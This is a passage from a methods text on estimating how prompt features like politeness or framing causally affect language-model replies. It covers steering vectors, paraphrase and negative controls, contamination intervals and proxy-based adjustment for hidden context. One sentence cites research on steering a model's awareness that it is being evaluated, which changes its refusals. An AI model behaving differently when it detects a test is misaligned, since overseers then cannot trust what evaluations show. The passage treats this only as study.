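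This affects the ratio estimator. Adding v₀ doesn't change the reduced form, because the output stays the same, but it can change the measured first stage. Suppose a researcher measures perceived politeness with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a politeness score from the activations of the steered layer. Steering with v raises the completion rate by 2 points and the score by 0.5, so the estimated effect is 4 points per unit of perceived politeness. Steering with v + v₀ also raises the completion rate by 2 points, but if the probe picks up v₀ as well, the score might rise by 1, which would make the estimated effect 2 points per unit. We can't use the model's replies to choose between the two estimates.

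Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and formality. They built two vectors for each trait, one from the average difference between contrasting prompts and the other from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two politeness vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 in both models (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The replies produced with these two vectors differed in politeness by 0.09 standard deviations in Llama and 0.25 in Qwen. Adding ten random vectors at right angles to the original changed the politeness of the replies by an average of 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen.

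They treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. Most results meet this standard, but politeness is one of the less clear cases. Qwen's two politeness vectors exceeded it, and so did the average for Llama in a further test with 50 random directions (0.24). Small differences can also arise because the steering does little. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the sentiment of the replies differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors may have worked equally well, or neither may have had much effect. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these results, but it holds only approximately and only for small changes.

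A steering vector can also affect the output without acting through the intended feature. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can also change refusals directly. A politeness vector might similarly make replies longer because polite training texts tend to get long answers.

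A practical check is to build several politeness vectors from different sets of prompts and calculate the ratio for each. If the ratios differ by more than sampling noise, at least one vector probably violates exclusion, unless the vectors change the model's perception of different requests. If the ratios agree, the vectors may still share a fault, especially if the polite prompts in every set were also longer and more formal than the curt ones.

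## Negative controls

Estimates that share the same bias can agree and all be wrong. A negative control tests for that bias directly, using a comparison in which the effect should be zero. The zero-first-stage test of dialect on OLMo2 was one example.

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment without the key ingredient to see whether the result still appears. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with popularizing the idea in epidemiology in 2010. Political scientists and economists call a closely related check a placebo test, according to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*.

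### Control treatments and control outcomes

A negative-control treatment is a prompt edit that should not affect the output. For example, an experiment on politeness could reword "Summarize this contract" as "Write a summary of this contract", which keeps the task and the tone. If that edit changes how often the reply is complete, a similar change after a polite rewrite may not be caused by politeness.

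An analyst with only a log could use the tone of a message the same user sent last week, in a separate conversation, as a negative control. If the product stores no memory, the model never sees that message. Suppose that, among users who are equally polite today, those who were polite last week get complete replies more often. Last week's tone can't be the cause, so the users must differ in some other way, perhaps in which company's assistant they use.

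A negative-control outcome is a property of the output that the feature should not affect. In the earlier log that mixes a law firm's assistant with a shopping assistant, suppose the law firm's system prompt requires every reply to end with "This is not legal advice." The user's tone should not affect whether that line appears. If it appears in 60% of replies to polite messages and 20% of replies to curt ones, a larger share of the polite messages must have gone to the law firm's assistant. Any difference in completeness between the two groups of replies could then come from the system prompts.

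### Sharing the bias without the effect

Lipsitch and colleagues require a negative control to lack the causal effect and to share the bias of the main comparison. For a control treatment, we can write

main difference = effect of the feature + bias

control difference = bias in the control

Last week's tone fails the first requirement if the product stores memories, because the earlier message could influence today's reply. The second requirement is easier to overlook. An analyst worried about hidden system prompts might check whether the model gets the contract's date right as often for curt users as for polite ones. Tone shouldn't affect this, but the system prompts probably don't either, so finding no difference wouldn't ease the worry.

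No test can confirm that a control shares the bias, so researchers have to argue that it does, but they rarely do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% didn't specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, explain that a difference in the control may come from a bias that the main comparison doesn't have, and that a control difference of zero may come from two biases that cancel. For example, a rewriter might fix typos in the control, which helps, and drop details, which hurts by the same amount. If it fixes typos but keeps the details when it makes a request polite, the control difference will be zero but the main comparison will be biased. A small bias in the control can also accompany a large one in the main comparison. Simple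 subtraction is only correct if the two biases are equal, an assumption they call "restrictive and probably unrealistic".

Negative controls are also poor at detecting some biases that push an estimate towards zero. If a rewriter barely changes the tone of the prompts it is supposed to make polite, the estimated effect and the control will both be near zero, and nothing will look wrong. For such cases, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which are comparisons with a known effect. Failing to find that effect reveals a fault in the method.

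### Paraphrases as controls

Researchers often edit an attribute in a prompt, count how many answers change, and conclude that the attribute caused those changes. Yang and colleagues object that models also change their answers after harmless edits, and they use paraphrases as a control treatment to measure how often this happens.

In the medical exam questions described earlier, the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but this gap was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Gender therefore seems to have affected the larger model slightly more than rewording did.

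A paraphrase is a fair control only if it changes about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens in medical cases. As that share rose, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage the problem at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. They therefore had GPT-5.2, which wrote the paraphrases, try up to 50 times to match the share of tokens changed by each edit to within half a percentage point. For a gender swap that changed one token, the matched paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

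Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 medical cases. The MedPerturb paper had reported that changes to a patient's gender or writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models with four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language ("really", exclamations). They compared each edit with a matched paraphrase and with a simpler control, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." For the question about managing at home, the table shows the percentage of answers that changed under each edit minus the percentage that changed under each control.

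| Edit | 8B, against added sentence | 8B, against matched paraphrase | 70B, against added sentence | 70B, against matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Gender removed | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | +12 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Colourful language | +26 | +17 | +10 | +2 |

Compared with the added sentence, the two style edits seem to have a large influence. Most of that influence disappears when the control changes as much text as the edit. The remaining 17 points may be a slight overestimate, because some colourful versions were so long that GPT-5.2 couldn't produce a paraphrase that changed as much text.

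Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests against the matched paraphrase. After correction for multiple testing, 5 were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Counting 5 out of 120 overstates the amount of evidence, because the tests applied five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit clearly beat the paraphrase in 2 of those combinations. With only 100 cases, the tests would have missed many real but modest effects.

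A weaker control is to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and measure the sampling noise. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers by more than this noise, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than the paraphrase did. A researcher who checked only for sampling noise would have reported many more effects. But Yang and colleagues point out that the noise test also used a different statistic and was less demanding, so the choice of control doesn't explain the whole difference.

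As a positive control, to check that their procedure could find an effect, they also swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed 87% of its answers and the 70B model 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. On the 8B model, four of the five measures did not differ significantly from the paraphrase, and the fifth barely did (p = 0.046). The procedure can therefore detect a very strong effect and rarely reports one that isn't there, but neither check shows how well it detects small effects.

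### "No larger than a paraphrase" does not mean zero

It is tempting to subtract 14.1% from 14.9% and conclude that gender changes 0.8% of the answers. But a flip rate, the share of answers that change, ignores the direction of each change. Here are two imaginary edits to 100 medical cases:

| | From "see a doctor" to "stay at home" | From "stay at home" to "see a doctor" | Flip rate | Net change in "see a doctor" |
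|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 points |
| Patient changed from male to female | 12 | 2 | 14% | −10 points |

Both edits have the same flip rate, but the second makes the model send ten fewer patients in every hundred to a doctor, a difference that matters to an auditor looking for discrimination.

Even when influences on the answer have no consistent direction, subtracting the size of one from their combined size doesn't give the size of the other. In their simulations, Yang and colleagues assume that an attribute shifts the log-odds of an answer by a random amount, and that the wording adds independent noise. If the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 0.5 for the attribute's effect, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. An attribute with half as much influence as the wording therefore increases the typical shift by only 12%.

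A small but consistent effect is even harder to see this way. Suppose politeness raises every request's completion rate by 2 points, while incidental wording changes move each rate up or down by about 20 points. The typical change, ignoring direction, is 20 points after a paraphrase and 20.1 after a polite rewrite. But averaging the signed changes over 1,000 requests gives an estimate of 2 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which is clear evidence of an effect.

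Yang and colleagues mainly address this problem by keeping the direction of the change when there is a reason to expect one. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They then swapped the gendered words and measured the log-odds of "professor" relative to a matched paraphrase, counting swaps to female as +1 and swaps to male as −1. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. However, the models were usually far more certain than 50%, so few answers changed, and the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than for paraphrases. An auditor who looked only at that difference might have called the model practically unbiased.

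They also recommend comparing the probabilities of the possible answers before and after an edit. A fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of "yes" leaves the flip rate unchanged, but a measure based on probabilities detects it. These measures were much more sensitive in the simulations. Most still ignore the direction of the change, and they need access to the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. They also don't suit open-ended replies such as summaries.

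The lack of direction matters most in their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Describing a person as Black instead of White raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 comparisons between groups was significant against a matched paraphrase, but the researchers tested only whether the demographic edit moved the answers more than a paraphrase did. They didn't test whether it moved them consistently in one direction. Their directional regression wasn't used here because each comparison set one group against a fixed reference profile. They could still compare the average signed shift from each demographic edit with that from its paraphrases, which would be more informative about discrimination.

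A paraphrase may also change the meaning. "Fairly intense" is arguably stronger than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might respond to the difference. Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. They argue that such changes make their test conservative, because the edit's effect then has to exceed the real effects in the control. They therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the control, and the edit may still have had an effect.

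Yang and colleagues' replication of a study of pain treatment raises a different concern, that the control may have its own bias. GPT-2 Large gave significantly different probabilities of denying treatment in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. In four of the five, paraphrasing also changed the average probability significantly, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was responsible. Before correction for multiple testing, all 28 sets of paraphrases shifted the average significantly. But the demographic versions were made by filling in a template, while the paraphrases came from a rewriter. If the model reacted to the rewriter's style, the paraphrases had a bias that the demographic comparison lacked, so their effect doesn't explain the differences between groups.

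A model can still have a problem when swapping the patient's gender changes its answers no more often than a paraphrase does. If the swap changes 15% of the answers, some men and women with identical symptoms get different advice. When the changes go equally in both directions, the model is unreliable rather than biased against one gender, and the remedy is to make it less sensitive to wording in general.

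### Turning a control into an interval

If the control and the main comparison are unlikely to have exactly the same bias, we can allow for a limited mismatch. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses this approach to detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training. It compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question and on two new versions with the same facts and answer. Higher accuracy on the public wording suggests that the model has seen it before, but the new versions might also be slightly harder.

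The control is a set of new questions that were never public. Each has a first version, written like a public question, and two rewrites made under the same rules as before. The model can't have seen any of them, so a gap in accuracy here must come from the rewriting or from chance. Opoku and Banahene assume that the rewriting gap for the public questions differs from the control gap by at most ρ, the allowed mismatch. If the main gap lies between L and U, and the control gap between L_C and U_C, then

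effect of exposure lies between L − U_C − ρ and U − L_C + ρ

The same calculation works for a prompt feature. Suppose a rewriter makes a set of curt requests polite, and the completion rate rises by 4 to 8 points. The same rewriter rephrases a second set of curt requests without changing the tone, and their completion rate rises by 2 to 6 points. With ρ = 1, the side effects of the polite rewrites lie between 2 − 1 = 1 and 6 + 1 = 7 points. The effect of politeness therefore lies between 4 − 7 = −3 and 8 − 1 = 7 points. This interval includes zero, although the uncorrected one was entirely positive.

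If each of the two original intervals has 97.5% confidence, the combined one has at least 95%, provided the mismatch is no larger than ρ. When the two sets of requests are independent and large enough for a normal approximation, adding the variances gives a narrower interval, here about −1.5 to 5.5. More data would narrow it further, but not below the 2 points of width that come from ρ. Even if the researcher knew that the main gap was exactly 6 points and the control gap exactly 4, the interval would still be 1 to 3.

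The interval is misleading if ρ is too small. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points and 800 questions in each set, intervals meant to contain the true effect at least 95% of the time did so only 44.5% of the time with ρ = 0, 93.1% of the time with ρ = 2.5 points, and almost always with ρ = 5 points. Opoku and Banahene therefore fix a range of values for ρ before seeing the results and report the interval for each one.

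The method found no evidence of contamination when applied to five open models on two benchmarks, in any of the ten combinations. But the control sets had only 60 and 40 questions, compared with 200 public questions from each benchmark, so the intervals were very wide. In simulations, the full procedure flagged a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on the other. The paper recommends making the control set at least as large as the main one.

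The control gap can also depend on how researchers score the answers. When Opoku and Banahene scored answers to science questions by the probability of each option's text, no model had a control gap clearly different from zero. When they had the models write the letter of their answer instead, two models did 8.8 points better on the first versions than on the rewrites, although they had seen neither version. A control for a prompt study should therefore use the same outcome and scoring as the main comparison.

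### When both versions carry the effect

Opoku and Banahene also tested how much contamination their method could detect. They fine-tuned four small models, each four times, on the exact wording of 100 public mathematics questions and left another 100 out. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points relative to the questions left out, but accuracy on new versions of the leaked questions, which the models had never seen, also rose by 19 points. Their method compares the two wordings, so it detected only the 6-point difference and missed an estimated 76% of the leak's effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

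In one model, StableLM-2, accuracy rose by 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 points on the new versions, so an audit would have found a gap of −3 points and no sign of contamination. The models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and the leak was concentrated, so the missed share could be quite different in larger models with ordinary training.

The same problem can affect any method that compares a text with its rewrite, because the comparison cancels whatever the two versions share. For example, suppose politeness raises the completion rate by 4 points, and a control for tone uses a supposedly neutral rewriter that turns "Summarize this contract" into "I'd like a summary of this contract", which is about half as polite as the fully polite version. If the effect is proportional to politeness, the control itself raises the rate by about 2 points, and subtracting that would roughly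 halve the estimate.

### Placebo notes and shuffled labels

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, studied a kind of framing that can be edited out more cleanly. They added a note giving a wrong answer to trivia questions, such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]". In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it.

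A note might change a model's answer just by mentioning the wrong answer, X. To test this, Kumar and Chopra kept the question and X the same and varied only how authoritative the source sounded, from a hedged suggestion to a verified source. In all five open-weight models, the hedged note overturned the fewest correct answers and the verified one the most, although two intermediate wordings did not always fall in order. Every version mentioned X, so mentioning it can't explain the difference. The notes could still differ in other ways, such as confidence and length, but comparing them comes much closer to measuring the effect of authority than comparing a note with no note.

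They then steered the models' activations with an "authority" vector on prompts that contained no note. At the best setting for each model, this overturned between 16.1% and 58.8% of correct answers in four of the five. Several controls tested different explanations for the result:

| Control | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vector built from a plain factual note of the same length | Extra text, its format and its position | 0.0% to 2.9% of correct answers overturned |
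| Vector built after shuffling the labels of the training prompts | The procedure for building and adding a vector | No increase over the baseline |
| Random vector | The disturbance to the activations | Within 1 to 2 points of no steering |

These results make it unlikely that any added text or disturbance would have the same effect. But the researchers chose the main results by searching over layers and strengths, and tested the random vector at only one layer per model and two strengths above zero. A search can produce a large effect by chance. For the fifth model, Gemma-4, the best setting overturned 10.6% of the correct answers, but only 1.7% in a rerun. OLMo-3.1's 58.8% is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, but Qwen3.5's 16.1% is less certain. Applying the same search to the controls would settle whether the search explains the difference.

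Shuffled labels are also useful with a log, but only for finding errors in the analysis. An analyst can randomly reassign the labels "polite" and "curt" and rerun the whole analysis. The average effect over many shuffles should be zero, and if it isn't, the code or the statistical method has a fault. But shuffling also breaks the link between tone and every confounder, so the result would be zero even if hidden system prompts caused the entire original gap. Opoku and Banahene use a similar check, in which they randomly label one version of each control question as the original. They note that it tests the scoring and the code, but doesn't show that a public question is comparable to a new one.

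### Choosing controls for tone and framing

Researchers should choose a negative control to detect a particular bias. For example, a model asked to make a text polite may also tidy it. The control should then be a rewrite by the same model that leaves the tone alone, with an equally long instruction and a similar number of changed tokens. People who don't know which version is which should confirm that the tone stayed the same. When both rewrites start from the same requests, this is the design of Guo and colleagues. A double rewrite is another way to cancel the tidying. Researchers still have to allow for some mismatch, because adding politeness may take heavier editing than rephrasing.

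One way to choose ρ is to use many controls. Bots and colleagues describe a method by Schuemie and colleagues that estimates the effects of dozens of treatments known to have no effect, then uses the spread of those estimates to judge the main one. This takes little effort with query access. Suppose 50 kinds of tone-neutral edit, each applied to a large set of requests, change the completion rate by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A polite rewrite that raises the rate by 6 points is then 2.5 standard deviations above the average control, while a 3-point rise is unremarkable. The comparison depends on which edits are included. If none of them adds a reason or turns a command into a question, the spread will be too small.

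The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as a null result for the control. A good rule is that the whole confidence interval must lie within a margin that would be harmless in the main comparison. This is better than requiring only that the result not be statistically significant, because a control with few enough replies will almost always pass that test. If about 75% of replies are complete, estimating a gap to within one percentage point either way takes roughly 14,400 independent replies to each version. Collecting that many would be expensive with people but is often affordable with a model.

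A study of tone also needs a positive control. Adding "in one sentence" to each request should shorten the replies dramatically, which checks that the outcome measure works. Asking raters whether the polite versions sound more polite checks the rewriter. In a study of logged conversations, the main worry is hidden context rather than tidying by a rewriter, so a fixed disclaimer or the user's tone in an unrelated conversation is a better control than any paraphrase.

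Framing needs different controls because the edit may change the question. "What makes this policy harmful?" is a good paraphrase of "Why is this policy harmful?", so comparing the two shows how much the answer depends on incidental wording. But it doesn't show the effect of changing "Is this policy harmful?" to either of them. A control for that change would have to replace a "whether" question with a "why" question without introducing a slant. Changing "Does this policy apply to renters?" to "Why does this policy apply to renters?" is close to such a control, but the topic is so different that any defensible ρ would be large.

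It is usually better to change the comparison so that the question stays fixed. A researcher can compare "Why is this policy harmful?" with "Why is this policy beneficial?", which have the same form but opposite slants. A difference between the answers shows how the model responds to the direction of the slant, but not how either version compares with a neutral question. When the frame is a separate sentence, such as "Many people consider this policy harmful," the researcher can use a control sentence of the same length without the slant, such as "Many people have discussed this policy recently." The researcher can also vary the strength of the frame, as Kumar and Chopra did, by attributing the same claim first to "a few people" and then to "most experts". For a negative-control outcome, the researcher can use the same prompt to ask for the year the policy took effect, which the slant should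 not change.

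## Using two proxies for hidden context

A negative control can show that hidden context distorts a comparison, but not by how much. Two suitable controls together can sometimes measure the distortion, which lets the analyst remove it. Statisticians call this method proximal causal inference and the two controls proxies for the unmeasured confounder. In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved that two proxies can be enough to identify a causal effect, even if nobody knows how accurately either one reflects the confounder.

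The method suits an analyst who has only a log and suspects that something unrecorded, such as a stored memory or the user's expertise, affects both the prompts' tone and the model's replies.

### A worked example

The earlier log mixes a law firm's assistant with a shopping assistant and doesn't record which is which. Suppose the law firm's assistant gives complete replies to 80% of curt messages and 82% of polite ones, and the shopping assistant to 60% and 62%. Politeness therefore raises the rate of complete replies by 2 percentage points in both products. The law firm's assistant ends 70% of its replies with "This is not legal advice", and the shopping assistant ends 10% that way. The log also records each user's tone in a separate conversation last week.

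| Tone today | Tone last week | From the law firm (hidden) | Disclaimer in reply | Complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | Curt | 10% | 16% | 62% |
| Curt | Polite | 30% | 28% | 66% |
| Polite | Curt | 50% | 40% | 72% |
| Polite | Polite | 70% | 52% | 76% |

If half of today's messages are polite, and three quarters of the users in each group had the same tone last week, the raw gap in completeness is 12 points (75% versus 63%). The analyst can adjust this gap to 2 points without seeing the hidden column.

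Among users with the same tone today, those who were polite last week get the disclaimer 12 points more often and complete replies 4 points more often. Last week's tone affects neither, so both gaps come from differences in the mix of products. These differences therefore raise completeness by a third as much as they raise the disclaimer rate. Among users with the same tone last week, those who are polite today get the disclaimer 24 points more often. Today's tone doesn't affect the disclaimer, so this gap also comes from the mix, which must account for 24 / 3 = 8 points of completeness. These users get complete replies 10 points more often, so politeness today accounts for the remaining 2 points.

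The algebra follows the same steps. Let A be today's tone, Z last week's tone, W the disclaimer, U the hidden product and Y completeness. Then

E[Y | A, Z] = b₀ + b₁A + b₂E[U | A, Z]

E[W | A, Z] = c₀ + c₁E[U | A, Z]

where b₁ is the effect of politeness. Solving the second equation for E[U | A, Z] and substituting it into the first gives

E[Y | A, Z] = constant + b₁A + (b₂ / c₁)E[W | A, Z]

The hidden variable has dropped out of the equation. In practice, the analyst first predicts the disclaimer from both tones, then regresses completeness on today's tone and the predicted disclaimer rate. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, call this proximal two-stage least squares and note that ordinary instrumental-variable software can run it.

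Adjusting for the disclaimer itself would not work, because it identifies the product too poorly. If the disclaimer is unrelated to completeness within each product, the gap in completeness between replies to polite and curt messages is still 9.5 points among replies with the disclaimer and 8.5 points among those without it. Among replies with the disclaimer, 93% of those to polite messages come from the law firm, compared with 55% of those to curt ones.

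### Bridge functions and completeness

The regressions assume that politeness has the same effect in both products. A bridge function avoids that assumption. It assigns a number to each combination of tone and disclaimer so that the numbers average to the correct completion rate within each hidden product.

For curt messages, the numbers are 90 for a reply with the disclaimer and 56.7 for a reply without it. These numbers average 80 at the law firm, where 70% of replies have the disclaimer, and 60 at the shop. The analyst doesn't know the disclaimer rate at either business, but can find the numbers from the two curt rows of the table, because only 90 and 56.7 average 62 when 16% of replies have the disclaimer and 66 when 28% do. The two polite rows give 92 and 58.7 in the same way. Over the whole log, 34% of replies have the disclaimer, so the averages are 68 for curt messages and 70 for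 polite ones, and the effect is 2 points.

This works only if the proxies reflect every aspect of the hidden variable, a condition called completeness. When all the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable. For example, if the log also contained a coding assistant as a third product, the presence or absence of a disclaimer would give only two categories, too few to distinguish the products. With too few categories, analysts generally cannot determine the size of the effect, although Miao and colleagues show that they can sometimes still test whether it is zero.

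Proxies that barely meet the condition give unstable estimates. If last week's tone shifted the disclaimer rate by 1.2 points instead of 12, and completeness by 0.4 points instead of 4, a 0.1-point error in the completeness shift would move the estimated effect by 2 points.

### The assumptions

In general terms, the method needs a tone-side proxy, such as last week's tone, and an output-side proxy, such as the disclaimer. They have to meet four conditions besides completeness:

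- The tone-side proxy does not affect the output, except through today's tone. It may affect today's tone.
- Today's tone does not affect the output-side proxy. That proxy may affect the output.
- The two proxies are related only through the hidden variable.
- The hidden variable and the recorded ones together account for all the confounding.

An analyst can use the log to check whether the proxies are associated among messages of the same tone, as they should be, but can't use it to confirm any of the four conditions. Those conditions describe what happens when the hidden variable is held fixed. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues accept this, but think it is easier to judge whether a particular variable meets such conditions than whether the recorded variables capture all confounding.

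Small violations can change the estimate a lot. If last week's tone directly raised completeness by 1 point, the gap of 4 would become 5, and the estimate would be 10 − 5 × 24 / 12 = 0. If today's politeness raised the disclaimer rate by 6 points, the gap of 24 would become 30, and the estimate would again be 0.

### Drawing both proxies from text

Suitable proxies are hard to find among the columns of a table, so *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) proposes drawing them from text. In its main example, doctors choose between two drugs for a stroke, and the hidden confounder is an irregular heartbeat that is missing from the structured records. A language model classifies whether each patient probably has the condition, based on a clinical note. The classification is zero-shot, meaning the model is given no labelled examples. A second model does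 the same with a different note, and the two classifications serve as the proxies.

The two models have to read different notes because the proxies must be related only through the hidden condition. If both models read the same note, an odd phrase in it could skew both proxies. Both notes also have to predate the treatment, since a later note could reflect the drug or its results.

Chen and colleagues can't test the conditions, so they use a rough check based on the odds ratio, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no variables are associated and equals 1 when there is no association. The proxies should have an odds ratio above 1, because both are meant to detect the same hidden context, but a very high one suggests that something else links them. The analyst chooses an upper limit and proceeds only if the whole confidence interval lies between 1 and that limit. Chen and colleagues used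 a limit of 2 in their experiments.

In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, using separate texts for the two proxies gave estimates of 1.304 with one model and 1.343 with two. Using the same text for both proxies gave 1.430 with one model and 1.407 with two, and neither confidence interval contained the true effect. Both same-text cases failed the check, with odds ratios that were practically infinite for one model and about 8 for two.

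The next experiments used real hospital notes and diagnoses, with simulated treatments and outcomes so that the true effect was known. In the main results, two combinations of diagnosis, notes and models passed the check, and both gave estimates with little bias. One combination that failed used nursing and radiology notes to detect coronary artery disease. Some patients had other illnesses, such as lung cancer, that influenced both notes. For high blood pressure, the classifiers were right only 49% and 52% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the more common answer.

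Two passing cases are not much evidence, and applying the upper limit of 2 strictly can mean discarding accurate proxies and keeping weak ones. If half the patients have a condition, and two independent classifiers each identify it correctly 90% of the time, their odds ratio is about 21. The proxies in the law firm example are valid by construction, yet their odds ratio is about 3.

### Extensions since 2024

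Later work mostly tries to make the choice of proxies less arbitrary. *Contrastive Proxy Forests* (Hong, Gao and Liu, 2026) learns both proxies from large records by keeping only the information that two kinds of record share. If the conditions hold for the records as a whole, anything the two kinds share beyond the recorded variables must come from the hidden variable, while a note-writer's habits affect only the notes. The method must learn the proxies from patients outside the analysis. In one example, learning them from the patients under analysis created a correlation of 0.64 between the proxies after adjustment for the hidden variable, compared with −0.02 when using separate patients.

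A test of the method on 7,336 hospital patients with an irregular heartbeat used clinical notes and electrocardiograms to estimate how much the drug warfarin delays strokes. The method's estimate was 1.84 extra stroke-free days over about eight months, within the range of 1.15 to 1.86 implied by randomized trials. Adjusting only for recorded variables gave 0.62 days, and proxies picked by hand gave 2.82. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is best.

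Other papers relax the requirement for two proxies with fixed roles. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, divides the proxies into blocks and needs at least one block that doesn't affect the treatment. The analyst doesn't have to know which one, as long as the correct estimate is the most common among the divisions that pass a balance check. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) uses only one proxy, which must be unrelated to both the treatment and the outcome once the hidden variable is fixed.

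*Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) trains a neural network to find the proxies and penalizes the treatment-side proxy for being associated with the outcome. This association is a doubtful guide to validity, because a valid proxy can have it too. In the example above, last week's tone is a valid proxy, and it is associated with completeness because both depend on the product.

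### Why the prompt itself is a poor source

A prompt plays a different role in the analysis from a clinical note. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) distinguishes studies that use text as a record of context from studies in which the text is the treatment. It places the work of Chen and colleagues in the first group. Chen and colleagues assume that the notes affect only the proxies, though they show that this assumption can be relaxed to let one of the notes influence the doctor's choice of drug. A prompt, however, goes directly to the model that produces the outcome.

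Suppose the hidden variable is a note in the product's memory that the user is a lawyer, and a classifier rates how expert each prompt sounds. This rating can't be the tone-side proxy, because the words that make a prompt sound expert, such as "indemnity clause", also affect the reply. It can't be the output-side proxy either, because politeness may itself make a prompt sound more expert. Adjusting for the whole prompt would block the direct effect of its words, but it would also leave the rating with no variation, because the rating depends only on the prompt.

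The influence of tone on the rating is a case of treatment leakage. In *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) say leakage occurs when text depends on the treatment even with the confounder held fixed. They had GPT-2 write documents in which some paragraphs reflected the treatment and others the hidden confounder. The true effect was 5. Without adjusting for the hidden confounder, the estimate was −2.3, and adjusting for the full text gave −7.0. After they removed exactly the paragraphs that reflected the treatment, the estimate was 3.5, with a confidence interval that contained 5. When they also removed the paragraphs that reflected the confounder, the estimate was −2.9.

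This remedy requires the treatment to be in a separate part of the text. Hong and colleagues could delete every sentence about blood thinners from the clinical notes. Daoud and colleagues point out that the separation may fail when the treatment affects a text's whole tone, and in a study of politeness the tone is the treatment. Reducing the prompt to neutral facts first may leave traces of tone, as it may when the reduced prompt is used for statistical adjustment.

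### Earlier conversations and account data

Earlier conversations are more promising, because today's tone can't affect them. But if the product stores memories, earlier conversations can affect the reply directly, so they can't supply the tone-side proxy. Last week's tone then fails as a negative control for the same reason. OpenAI announced that from April 2025 ChatGPT's memory could draw on all of a user's past chats (quoted in Willison, 2025, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*).

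An earlier conversation might still serve as the output-side proxy, since that proxy is allowed to affect the output. But it has to be unrelated to today's tone once the hidden variable is fixed, and someone who habitually writes politely will have polite conversations in the log whatever the product has stored in memory. The topic of an earlier conversation is therefore a better choice than its tone. The tone-side proxy would have to come from somewhere the model doesn't read, such as an email to customer support.

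An analyst could avoid the memory problem by using only conversations with memory off. OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that users can turn memory off or open a temporary chat. The result would describe only people who do this, and they may write differently from other users. Hidden system prompts would also remain a problem.

Account data can be part of the input too. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier reproduces notes about a user that ChatGPT had in its context, including the account's age, the device and the average message length. An analyst might have chosen any of these as a proxy, assuming the model never saw it.

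Better candidates would be a job title from a sign-up form and a score on a separate training quiz, if neither reaches the model. Both reflect expertise, and neither is likely to directly change the tone of a prompt or the reply. They could still share other causes, such as the user's employer, which might also choose the system prompt. They may also capture only part of the hidden context, such as legal expertise, when a stored memory can also contain a preferred reply length, a native language or an old complaint. Gummadi, Holz and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and described the process that creates them as opaque, so an analyst would struggle to list everything the proxies need to capture.

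### When the whole input is known

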